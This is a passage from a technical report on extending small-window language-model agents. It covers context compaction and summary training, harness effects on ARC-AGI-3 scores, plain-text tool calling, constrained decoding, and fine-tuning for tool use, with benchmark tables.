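2. When the remaining space, C − |h|, falls below a threshold, add an instruction that asks the model for a summary. Theirs asks for the goal, the actions so far, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps.
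3. Build a shorter prompt from the standing instructions, the summary, and the last two turns word for word.
4. Continue the loop until space runs low again.

The threshold has to leave room for the summary. Li and colleagues use windows of 64K and 80K tokens and a threshold of 10,240. They always keep an action together with its result, since an error message isn't much use without the command that caused it. They allow at most three compactions per task, so an agent with an 80K window can work through up to 320K tokens.

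Li and colleagues' version keeps the user's request only as part of the summary, while *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) copies it unchanged into every new prompt. The copy takes up space, but it prevents a bad summary from overwriting the task.

Compaction is already routine. Chen and colleagues note in *Slipstream* that Anthropic recommends it at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, long before the window is full, because accuracy declines as the context fills. Outsiders can also reuse existing summary prompts. Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 from widely used agent systems in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, most of them from public code repositories.

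### Deleting, taking notes and delegating

A scaffold can also just delete old material. Min and Chen compared this with compaction on AppWorld (168 tasks in simulated apps) and OfficeBench (95 tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email). The scaffold shortened the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens on AppWorld or 2,048 on OfficeBench. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs, for two agent models.

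| How the scaffold makes room | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 84.1 | 85.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Deletes the oldest turns | 53.2 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| Deletes tool results that a separate model rates as unneeded | 74.8 | 60.9 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Compaction | 76.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 84.2 |

Compaction did best of the three methods in every column, and on OfficeBench it scored nearly as well as keeping the full history. The gap was widest on hard tasks. On AppWorld's 63 hardest, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.8% with the full history, 57.1% with compaction and 18.5% when the scaffold deleted the oldest turns. With deletion it also used 43 steps on average, against 14 with the full history, presumably because it kept looking up things it had already found.

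The scaffold can also store the full record, or the model's own notes, outside the window and load parts when needed. Nothing is permanently lost this way, but Chen and colleagues point out that the system then has to pick the right fragment from many similar ones, which is easy to get wrong.

An agent can also hand part of a task to a copy of the model that starts with an empty window. Only the short result the copy returns takes up space in the main agent's window. Two systems apply related ideas to inputs far longer than the window. In Recursive Language Models, the long text stays outside the prompt, and the model writes code to search it and to call copies of itself on pieces of it. MemAgent reads a long text piece by piece and rewrites a fixed-length memory after each piece, which is in effect compaction. In both, the length of the input depends on how many model calls the user will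 pay for, not on the size of the window. They suit questions about a long document better than a repair job in which each step depends on the one before.

### Compaction without training

Li and colleagues tested compaction on GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model they had fine-tuned on coding runs by a stronger model. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With an 80K window and compaction, the model solved 59.8% of the SWE-bench tasks and 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. With a 160K window and no compaction, it solved 59.5% and 20.6%. Compaction thus let the model work with half the window and no measurable loss in performance, even though it had not been fine-tuned to write summaries.

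That was a fairly gentle test, since long windows seldom fill. A smaller model in the same project wrote only about one summary per task with a 64K window. Jiang and colleagues tested a tighter limit on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. With a 128K window and no compaction, it solved 49.8% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 49.2% of BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer. With a 32K window, up to three compactions and no further training, it solved 45.8% and 40.7%, which are lower by about a twelfth and a sixth.

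Another model can write the agent's summaries. Li and colleagues kept one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the agent and changed only the model that summarised. The agent solved 49.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries by the stronger Qwen3.5-27B. An outsider could therefore pair a short-window model with a long-window open model that writes good summaries. This only makes sense if the short-window model is clearly better at the work itself, since otherwise they could use the long-window model for everything.

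### Training a model to write better summaries

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and then adjusts its weights to make the outputs that led to success more likely. In CompactionRL these outputs include the summaries. All actions and summaries in a run share one reward, based on whether the agent solved the task. Li and colleagues don't grade the summaries separately, because a hand-made measure may not capture which details the agent will need.

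This setup needs two corrections. Summaries are much shorter than the stretches of work between them, so the training averages over tokens. If it averaged over segments, a run with many compactions would count for more than a run with few. The other problem is timing. The training treats each segment as a separate text, and a naive version puts the final reward at the end of every segment, as if an early summary had led straight to success. Li and colleagues reduce the credit for each segment by the factor

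(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model generated in later segments, γ is 1 and λ is slightly below 1. If λ is 1 − 1/30,000, for example, a summary with another 30,000 tokens after it gets 37% of the credit it would otherwise have had. Both corrections matter. GLM-4.5-Air's score on SWE-bench was 66.4% with both, 60.0% without the averaging over tokens and 63.0% without the timing factor.

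The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with a 64K window for GLM-4.7-Flash and an 80K window for GLM-4.5-Air.

| Method | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 47.3 | 14.6 | 57.8 | 18.0 |
| Untrained compaction | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, compaction added later | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
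| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Some of the gain comes from practice at coding. When Li and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air by ordinary reinforcement learning with a 160K window, it solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. CompactionRL, with a window half as long, did only 2.4 points better. Still, a model can learn to work at least as well from summaries as from a much longer record. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, has since used the method to train the open GLM-5.2, so some downloadable models already have this skill.

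RECAP gives the summaries a signal of their own. Jiang and colleagues reason that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. After a compaction, the agent acts on a short context h̃. The training program takes the same actions and computes how likely the model would have been to produce them with the full history h still in view. It then adds up the difference over every token of the agent's actions until the next compaction:

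D = Σ KL( π(· | h̃, s) ‖ π(· | h, s) )

Here π is the model's probability distribution for the next token, s is the text since the compaction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The training rewards summaries that give a low D. It also moves the model's actions after a compaction closer to those it would favour with the full history. Neither part requires additional runs.

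Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 300 tasks for each benchmark, with a 32K context window. Ordinary training on task success raised its BrowseComp-Plus score from 40.7% to 58.2%. Training with RECAP raised it to 62.8%, close to the 63.8% scored by a version trained and tested at 128K without compaction. On SWE-bench Verified, ordinary training raised the score by one point to 46.8%, while RECAP raised it to 51.1%, 4.4 points below the 128K version. When they cut the window to 16K, the model trained with RECAP still scored at least 60% on BrowseComp-Plus.

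To compute D, RECAP requires the model to process the old history plus everything since, which can be nearly twice as long as the working window. A model whose predictions collapse past 4,096 tokens cannot do that for a 4,096-token history, so an outsider would have to extend its window first.

### One model, two scores

Memory handling can greatly affect how well a strong model performs. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (testing scaffold) and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it writes itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management,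 including compaction.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" on the Standard harness and "high" on the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize ran every setting on both.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
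| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

Besides using compaction, the Provider Adapter differs from the other harness by preserving the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the gain comes from how the harness handles the conversation, but that is a guess, because the system's internals are private.

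On the Standard harness, Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize found these notes more precise than other models', but they were still a poor substitute for the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, Astra used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved under both harnesses.

OpenAI had made a similar comparison with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show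 a similar pattern.

Many press reports wrongly compared the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same mistake.

Users of an open-weight model can copy both features, because the reasoning appears on their own machine and they can keep as much as they like. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that memory handling matters, but OpenAI's July test used a window of 175,000 tokens, which makes the results weak evidence about windows of a few thousand.

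### What goes wrong in the summaries

Summarizing an agent's work requires predicting what the agent will need later, and the prediction is sometimes wrong. In their coding and web-search tests, Chen and colleagues found that omissions made up roughly 90% of compaction failures. In one search task, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified the correct one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never went back to the correct one. Summaries can also change instructions. One agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

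Min and Chen traced more failures to invented summary entries than to omitted information. They examined 35 failed runs on AppWorld, with summaries produced by the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. In 29 of the runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary, and earlier results supported that entry in only four cases. In a similar failure, a user wanted the agent to copy yesterday's habit log but record that he had not meditated today. The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". Language models did the tracing, but two independent rounds agreed on whether the failing action followed a summary entry. The OpenClaw prompt asks for decisions and to-do items, which may explain why its summaries contain so many invented ones.

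An agent that compacts repeatedly writes each new summary partly from the last one, which can carry errors forward. In Min and Chen's data, only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. But every summary contained about four unsupported entries, because the model invented new ones each time. Well-supported decisions and to-do items disappeared almost as fast, with 22.6% reappearing in the next summary, so each compaction largely rewrites the agent's plan. The agent may also act on a bad entry before it disappears.

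Both groups found fixes that don't change the agent's weights. Min and Chen use a separate model to check whether each entry has a source in the earlier results, and delete the entries that don't. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's AppWorld score from 76.8% to 82.1%, at a cost of less than a fifth of a cent per task, though MiniMax-M3's OfficeBench score fell by a point. Chen and colleagues let the agent keep working from the old context while a second process writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with what the agent did next, and the system repairs the summary if the two conflict. This raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 2.6 to 8.8 points, and a judge with only 2 billion parameters gave most of the benefit.

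### How small the window can get

Compaction has a fixed overhead, which matters more as the window shrinks. The prompt has to hold the standing instructions (I tokens), the previous summary (S tokens) and k recent turns of T tokens each, and it needs another S tokens of space for the next summary. In a window of W tokens, the number of new turns between two summaries is therefore

n = ⌊(W − I − 2S) / T⌋ − k

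where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The table uses the round numbers from the earlier turn budget, 1,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 per turn, with summaries of 1,000 tokens and one recent turn kept. The summary length is realistic, since those of the RECAP model averaged 709 tokens on search tasks and 1,003 on coding. The last column assumes that each summary preserves a given fact with 99% probability.

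| Window | New turns between summaries | Summaries in a 100-turn task | Chance that an early fact survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0, or 1 with no recent turn kept | 98 | 37% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 24 | 79% |
| 16,384 | 12 | 8 | 92% |
| 32,768 | 28 | 3 | 97% |
| 131,072 | 127 | 0 | 100% |

With a 4,096-token window, the agent would have to write a summary after nearly every action. A careful builder could do somewhat better by shortening the instructions, cutting long tool results, or having a second model with a longer window write the summaries. But tool results are often longer than 1,000 tokens, which would fill the window even sooner.

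Chen and colleagues have come closest to measuring this on long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, with ordinary compaction triggered at 4K, 6K and 8K tokens, Qwen3.5-9B solved 23.4%, 22.0% and 20.4% of the tasks, and Seed-OSS-36B solved 29.6%, 30.6% and 38.0%. They did not run either model without compaction, but Jiang and colleagues measured the same two with a 128K window and got 56.8% and 50.0%. The scaffolds differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that compaction at 4K lowers the score by between two fifths and three fifths. Despite this heavy loss, the models still work as agents, fixing roughly a quarter of the real software bugs in the benchmark. Scores also showed no obvious collapse between 8K and 4K, and the smaller model did slightly better at 4K.

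Min and Chen's losses at 4,096 and 2,048 tokens were much smaller, probably because their tasks were short. GPT-5.6 Luna needed about 12 steps per AppWorld task with its full history, and each analysed run contained two or three summaries. GPT-5.6 Luna is also a far stronger model than Qwen3.5-9B.

The 4,096-token limit only determined when the scaffold triggered compaction, and none of these models had a window that short. A long tool result could push the prompt well past the limit, and Min and Chen did not count the standing instructions and the task towards it. GPT-5.6 Luna's longest prompt per AppWorld task averaged 9,630 tokens. A model that produces nonsense past 4,096 tokens could not have done most of that work. On OfficeBench, with the 2,048-token trigger, the longest prompt averaged 3,980 tokens, which would just fit in a 4,096-token window.

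An outsider can also combine the two methods. Extending a 7B model from 4,096 tokens to 32K took about 200 GPU-hours with LongLoRA, and at 32K the 100-turn task needs three summaries instead of 98. But nobody seems to have tested compaction on a model whose window was extended with so little compute. Qwen3.5-4B did well at 32K partly because its developers had trained it for much longer texts. The extended Llama 2 models already made many mistakes at that length, and a model that misreads its history will probably summarise it badly too.

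## Acting without tool-call tokens or structured output

Most agent scaffolds are built for tool-call tokens and structured output, so a model released without them is inconvenient to build an agent on. But every action a language model takes starts as text, and a scaffold can parse an action from almost any text that follows a consistent pattern.

### The parts of a tool interface

A native tool interface consists of reserved tokens, a chat template that lists the tools, training examples of tool calls, and a parser in the scaffold. Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google, has a typical one. In an example from Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4*, the developer passes a weather function to the chat template, which writes its description into the prompt. When a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the model outputs a reserved token that opens a call, the function's name with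 Tokyo as its argument, a token that closes the call, and a token that announces a result. The developer's program then has to find the call, run the function and return the result.

Of the four parts, only the training examples teach the model anything about using tools.

Suppose the agent repairing the date program needs to open a file called dates.py. It could make the request in any of these forms:

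| Form | What the model outputs | What the scaffold searches for |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenised call | a reserved opening token, `call:read_file{path:dates.py}`, a reserved closing token | the two reserved tokens |
| JSON in plain text | `{"name": "read_file", "arguments": {"path": "dates.py"}}` | a passage in braces that parses as JSON |
| Shell command | `cat dates.py` in a fenced code block | the fence |

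Parsing tool calls from plain text takes a little more care than reading them from a structured field. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a system that sets up engineering simulations using Qwen 2.5-Coder models. These models write their calls as JSON in the ordinary reply instead of in the field that the agent software expects. The software first tries to read the whole reply as JSON. If that fails, it looks inside fenced blocks, then tries the first passage in braces, and finally tries to repair a cut-off call by adding the missing brackets.

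Reserved tokens have the advantage of rarely appearing by accident. A scaffold that searches plain text for commands might run an example that the agent only quoted from a file. Asking for an unusual label on commands reduces this risk. The testing toolkit EvalScope has a text mode for models without function calling, in which the scaffold expects one fenced block with a specific label per turn.

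### Agents that run on plain text

Text-based tool use is older than native tool interfaces. In ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, the model writes a thought and then an action as ordinary text, and the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result after the word "Observation". OpenAI released built-in function calling in 2023, but developers still plan for the older style. For example, the training data for *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model for agents on personal devices, presented tool results in many formats, including ReAct's, so that the model would work with different scaffolds.

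The best current example is mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent whose only tool is a shell (the program that runs typed commands). A shell is enough because the agent can read, search, edit and test code with commands. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) found that the core loop was 100 lines long and extracted commands from the model's reply without function calling. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that the agent scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

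It isn't clear which release of the agent earned that score. The SWE-bench maintainers, who use the agent to compare models, explain that versions 1.x read actions from the model's text while versions 2.x use tool calling, so scores from the two are not necessarily comparable. Only the 1.x scores are direct evidence that plain text is enough.

Specialised tools used to matter more. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an earlier system, SWE-agent, solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks with purpose-built commands for browsing and editing files than with a raw shell. They then tested two newer agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 100 software bugs and a set of self-contained computations. Each agent worked with its usual tools, with a shell plus read-only file tools, or with a single tool that runs code.

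Pass rates differed by less than three points between the tool sets, but costs differed more. The code-only version was 24.6% cheaper than the cheapest alternative for Claude on computations and 19.9% cheaper for Codex on bugs. It seemed to be more expensive for Claude on bugs, where every edit had to be a script. The code-only agents still sent their scripts through a native tool call, so the experiment shows that one general tool can replace many, but it doesn't show that tool-call tokens are unnecessary.

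### Plain text against native calls

Direct comparisons of the two interfaces give mixed results and depend heavily on the number of tools. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tested ten models as a customer-service assistant with seven tools and a mental-health assistant with eight. In the native version, each model received the tools as structured definitions and returned structured calls. In the plain version, it wrote a short thought and then every tool's name followed by "yes" or "no", which a simple text search could extract. Across 6,400 trials, the models picked exactly the right set of tools 69.1% of the time with native calls and 87.5% with plain text. Open-weight models gained most, from 58.7% to 84.8%.

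The plain version also used an average of 563 input tokens per trial, compared with 1,070. The difference is about an eighth of a 4,096-token window.

The advantage of plain text is probably smaller than these gains suggest. The tools took no arguments and each trial was a single turn, whereas an agent has to supply file names and commands over many turns. The plain prompt also made the model consider every tool one by one, which might help in any format. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, rose from 40% to 90%, but a gap that large may be due more to how the hosting service handled native calls than to the model.

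*MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic tasks that use real online tools, supports that suspicion. It compares native calls with a version that puts the tool definitions into the prompt and reads the calls from text, and Kimi K2 did about equally well in both formats. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Only the needed tools, native | Only the needed tools, text | Over 220 tools, native | Over 220 tools, text |
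|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | – | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.4 | 60.6 | – | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |

With a few tools, text calls worked as well as native calls for every model in the table except Claude Sonnet 4. With hundreds of tools, most models did much worse with text. That drop hardly matters for a model with a 4,096-token window, because the definitions of 220 tools took up about 44,000 tokens, or 200 each. Such a model has room for only a handful of tools in either format, though a shell needs just one definition.

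Claude often wrote a tool call and then invented the tool's reply. *MCPVerse* attributes this to a mismatch between the prompt's format and the one Claude was trained on. A model that was never trained on a native format would not have this conflict. A scaffold can also prevent invented replies by stopping generation as soon as a call ends.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, were more accurate on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, with the function descriptions in the prompt than with their own tool-call format. GPT-5 nano did better with plain prompting on simple tasks, but much better with native calls on tasks with several turns, which are closer to what an agent does.

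Models can also call tools by writing code instead of JSON. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared Python scripts with JSON calls for 14 models on 309 BFCL tasks. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, but the average score was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6% for JSON. Three older OpenAI models pulled the average down. Each scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts because it wrote the characters \n in place of line breaks, which crashed the scripts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.6 points higher with scripts. Again, the script was sent inside one native tool call, and the tools only returned their arguments.

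### Forcing a valid format

A model that has to write JSON from instructions alone will sometimes forget a bracket or add a sentence of explanation. Constrained decoding rules this out by changing which tokens the decoder may pick. It works as follows:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the required format into an automaton. This is a set of states with a start state, one or more accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and character. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) sets out the formal definition. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so full JSON needs a grammar whose rules can refer to themselves and a parser that keeps track of the open brackets.
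2. At each step, the software finds the set A of tokens that could come next without breaking the format.
3. It sets the score of every token outside A to minus infinity.
4. The decoder applies the softmax and samples a token, and the automaton moves to its next state.

If ℓ(v) is the model's score for token v, the probability of choosing v, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes it, becomes

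q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ_{w in A} exp(ℓ(w)) for v in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a scaffold accepts only an object with one field, "tool", whose value is "read" or "test". The probabilities below are invented and cover only a few candidate tokens.

| Step | Output so far | Allowed next | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | `{` | `Sure` 88%, `{` 12% | `{` 100% |
| 2 | `{` | `"tool":` | `"tool":` 82%, `}` 18% | `"tool":` 100% |
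| 3 | `{"tool":` | `"read"`, `"test"` | `"delete"` 67%, `"read"` 24%, `"test"` 9% | `"read"` 73%, `"test"` 27% |

In step 1, the model would have started with a friendly word, but the mask allows only the opening brace. In step 2, ordinary JSON would also allow a closing brace, which would make an empty object, but this format requires the field. In step 3, the scores are 3 for "delete", 2 for "read" and 1 for "test", and their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7. The mask removes "delete", so the probability of "read" is 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7), or 73%. After that, the only possible output is a closing brace and then the end of the text.

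The third step also shows the method's weakness. The model gave the highest probability to a tool that doesn't exist, and the decoder replaced it with a valid request to read a file. The scaffold then had a call it could run and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

A related problem is that the mask looks only one token ahead. Suppose the model gives 60% probability to a first token that leads to a valid ending 1% of the time, and 40% to one that always does. If one sampled whole outputs and discarded the invalid ones, 98.5% of the rest would start with the second token. Masked decoding still picks the first token 60% of the time, then forces the output towards an ending to which the model gave a low probability. The mask also doesn't make the model finish. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) says the guarantee doesn't cover "termination or semantic correctness", so a model can keep writing inside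 a quoted string until it runs out of tokens.

All of this happens in the decoder, after the model has computed its scores, so it works with any open-weight model. XGrammar, Outlines and SynCode are programs that already do this, and *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a version built for agents. If a release leaves out structured output, an outsider can add it by installing and configuring one of these programs.

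### Whether the format harms reasoning

Constrained decoding would be a poor remedy if forcing a format made the model reason worse, a claim that *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made prominent. The paper compared free-text answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers in a JSON format that the prompt specified. With JSON, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 48.9% for Llama 3 8B, from 76.0% to 49.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 86.5% to 23.4% for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost no accuracy.

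Some of this damage came from the set-up. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies and 23% of Llama's on this test did not parse. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall, since scores also fell where nearly every reply parsed. For Claude, though, these errors probably account for much of the drop, and constrained decoding would prevent them. On another task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so it answered without having reasoned. On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped. Tam and colleagues also ran JSON mode on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B using separate server software, as an outsider would with a model released without JSON mode.

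The opposite view is that the harm is mostly an artefact. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Fan's own experiment suggests that both sides are right about different cases. He gave models 100 hard competition problems and asked for free reasoning, for a JSON object with fields such as known values, approach and verified steps, or for prose covering the same points. The prose version separates the effect of the format from that of a longer, more demanding prompt. Accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, was as follows:

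| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

On easy problems, no model lost more than four points when using JSON. Fan concludes that the format takes up capacity that a model near its limit needs to solve the problem. Haiku lost points largely because it ran out of output tokens partway through the JSON object, not because it reasoned worse. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the token budget.

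The worst result came from forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call. It solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% when it could reason freely, because it output only the function's arguments, with no reasoning.

*The Format Tax* (2026) found that every open-weight model tested lost quality when asked for a specific format, while recent closed models mostly did not. Most of the loss came from the prompt asking for the format, and constrained decoding added little. An outsider using a released open-weight model would therefore lose quality with or without constrained decoding.

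Most of the loss from requiring structured output is avoidable, though. When Fan let the models reason freely and then convert the result to JSON, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini recovered 80 to 87% of what they had lost. A scaffold can do the same by leaving the thought unconstrained and applying the token mask only to the call, which follows ReAct's order of thought before action. Shell commands avoid most of the problem because they need little structure.

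### What the decoder cannot supply

A valid call can still name the wrong tool or the wrong file. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) scores format and tool choice separately. Watt-tool-8B, a small model specialised for tool calls, chose tools almost as well as GPT-4o (88.3 versus 89.0 out of 100) but matched the required format only 5.5% of the time. Constrained decoding would quickly fix that model's formatting problem. Filling in arguments is harder, and the best open-weight model in the test scored 75.5 on this.

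Arguments that depend on earlier results are harder still. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on NESTFUL, where one call needs a value that another call produces. None got more than 10.8% of the tasks exactly right. A Qwen3-8B trained specifically on arguments got 38.8%, so the other models lacked skill at filling in arguments. An agent fixing the date program meets this dependency all the time, for instance when a search returns the line number that its next edit needs.

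### Models released without tool tokens

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 with context windows of up to 128K tokens and no reserved tokens for tool calls. In *Function calling with Gemma 3*, on the model's Hugging Face page, jasonisaac asked how to call functions and was told to define the functions and the output format in the prompt. Willison reports in *Function calling with Gemma* that Google's documentation recommended two such prompts, one of which asks for Python-style calls. Schmid (2025) published a worked example, *Google Gemma 3 Function Calling Example*, on 14 March, within days of the release. Kulkarni (2025), in *Offline Function Calling*, describes a function-calling library and a command-line agent for Gemma models that a student built that summer while working with Google DeepMind for 12 weeks.

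The lack of tool-call tokens in Gemma 3 delayed almost no one, but Google wasn't trying to delay anyone. It had trained the model to follow instructions closely and told people how to prompt it. A developer who left out the tokens to limit a model would presumably not publish such prompts, though users could easily adapt the ones for Gemma.

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, seems to have offered little support for tools at first. In the Hugging Face thread *Tool / Function Calling*, one user reported that R1 didn't support tools, another said it seemed to work, and a third noticed that DeepSeek had just added code for tools to the chat template. Other people wrote their own templates. On Ollama, a service for downloading and running open models, a community version of R1 with a custom tool template has 26,500 downloads. The template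 in Ollama's *deepseek-r1* now includes a list of the available functions and instructions on which markers to print. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, offers function calling for every model, using a generic format when it doesn't recognise a model's template.

R1 could clearly choose tools using plain text. Johnson and colleagues list its May 2025 version as having no native tool calling, but with their yes-or-no format it picked the right tools 94.1% of the time, level with Claude Sonnet 4. *MCPVerse* ran the same version with native calls, so the limitation was probably in Johnson and colleagues' hosting service. The llama.cpp documentation, however, says the original R1 "seems reluctant to call any tools?" (question mark in the original).

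The hosting company Fireworks AI had a similar experience with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that R1 grew out of. DeepSeek never published a complete tool template for it, so Fireworks AI pieced one together from what the community had worked out. With this template, the model performed best when a single message led to one or more calls, and was "not great" at calling functions over several turns. Rebuilding the template didn't fix that weakness because it was in the model, and nearly all of an agent's work takes place over several turns.

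## Training a model to use tools and finish long tasks

A model learns in training to call functions well over several turns, so an outsider who wants that ability has to fine-tune. Fine-tuning can teach the format of a call, meaning the exact text that a scaffold will recognise, and the skill of carrying a task through, which includes deciding what to look at, noticing that an attempt failed and trying something else. Teaching the format takes few examples, and constrained decoding can often replace them. Teaching the skill takes thousands of examples, which now cost a few thousand dollars for a mid-sized coding agent. But nearly all the published prices are for models that already had tool training, a long window or both.

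### Learning the format

Researchers first tried training models to use tools in 2023, starting with models that had no tool training. FireAct fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 500 records of GPT-4 answering questions with a search tool, which raised its score on multi-step questions by a relative 77%. AgentTuning used 1,866 records from six kinds of task, mixed with ordinary chat data. ToolLLM used more than 120,000 examples covering some 16,000 online services. The services' replies were long, so the model's context window also had to be extended to 8,192 tokens by position interpolation. All three models learned to produce usable tool calls, but they were far too weak to repair real software.

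Watt-tool-8B, one of the small tool-calling models of 2025 and 2026, chose tools well but could barely follow the call format, so a model can be much better at one of these skills than the other. Tests of such models still use short chains of calls, whereas an agent repairing software makes dozens.

### Measuring the skill

Most of the evidence on longer tasks comes from coding, and most of that uses SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 real reports of bugs and missing features from 12 Python projects, nearly half of them from Django. The agent receives a report and the project's code and must write a patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete. The patch succeeds if it passes tests the agent can't see.

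Those tests are not fully reliable. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit that found tests rejecting valid fixes in most of the tasks that models often fail. It also cites a study in which stricter tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed, so a score of 50% might be nearer 40%. Because the projects are public, the models have probably also seen the code, and perhaps some of the fixes, in pretraining. These problems matter less when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning than when comparing different models, but the scores below are still rough.

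### What the examples have to contain

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from examples. They fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model, on 4,200 trajectories, which are full records of a stronger model's runs as a coding agent. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. A version trained on the same trajectories with the stronger model's reasoning removed, leaving only the tool calls, solved 23.0%. That is about the same as the 24.4% listed for Qwen 3-32B without this training.

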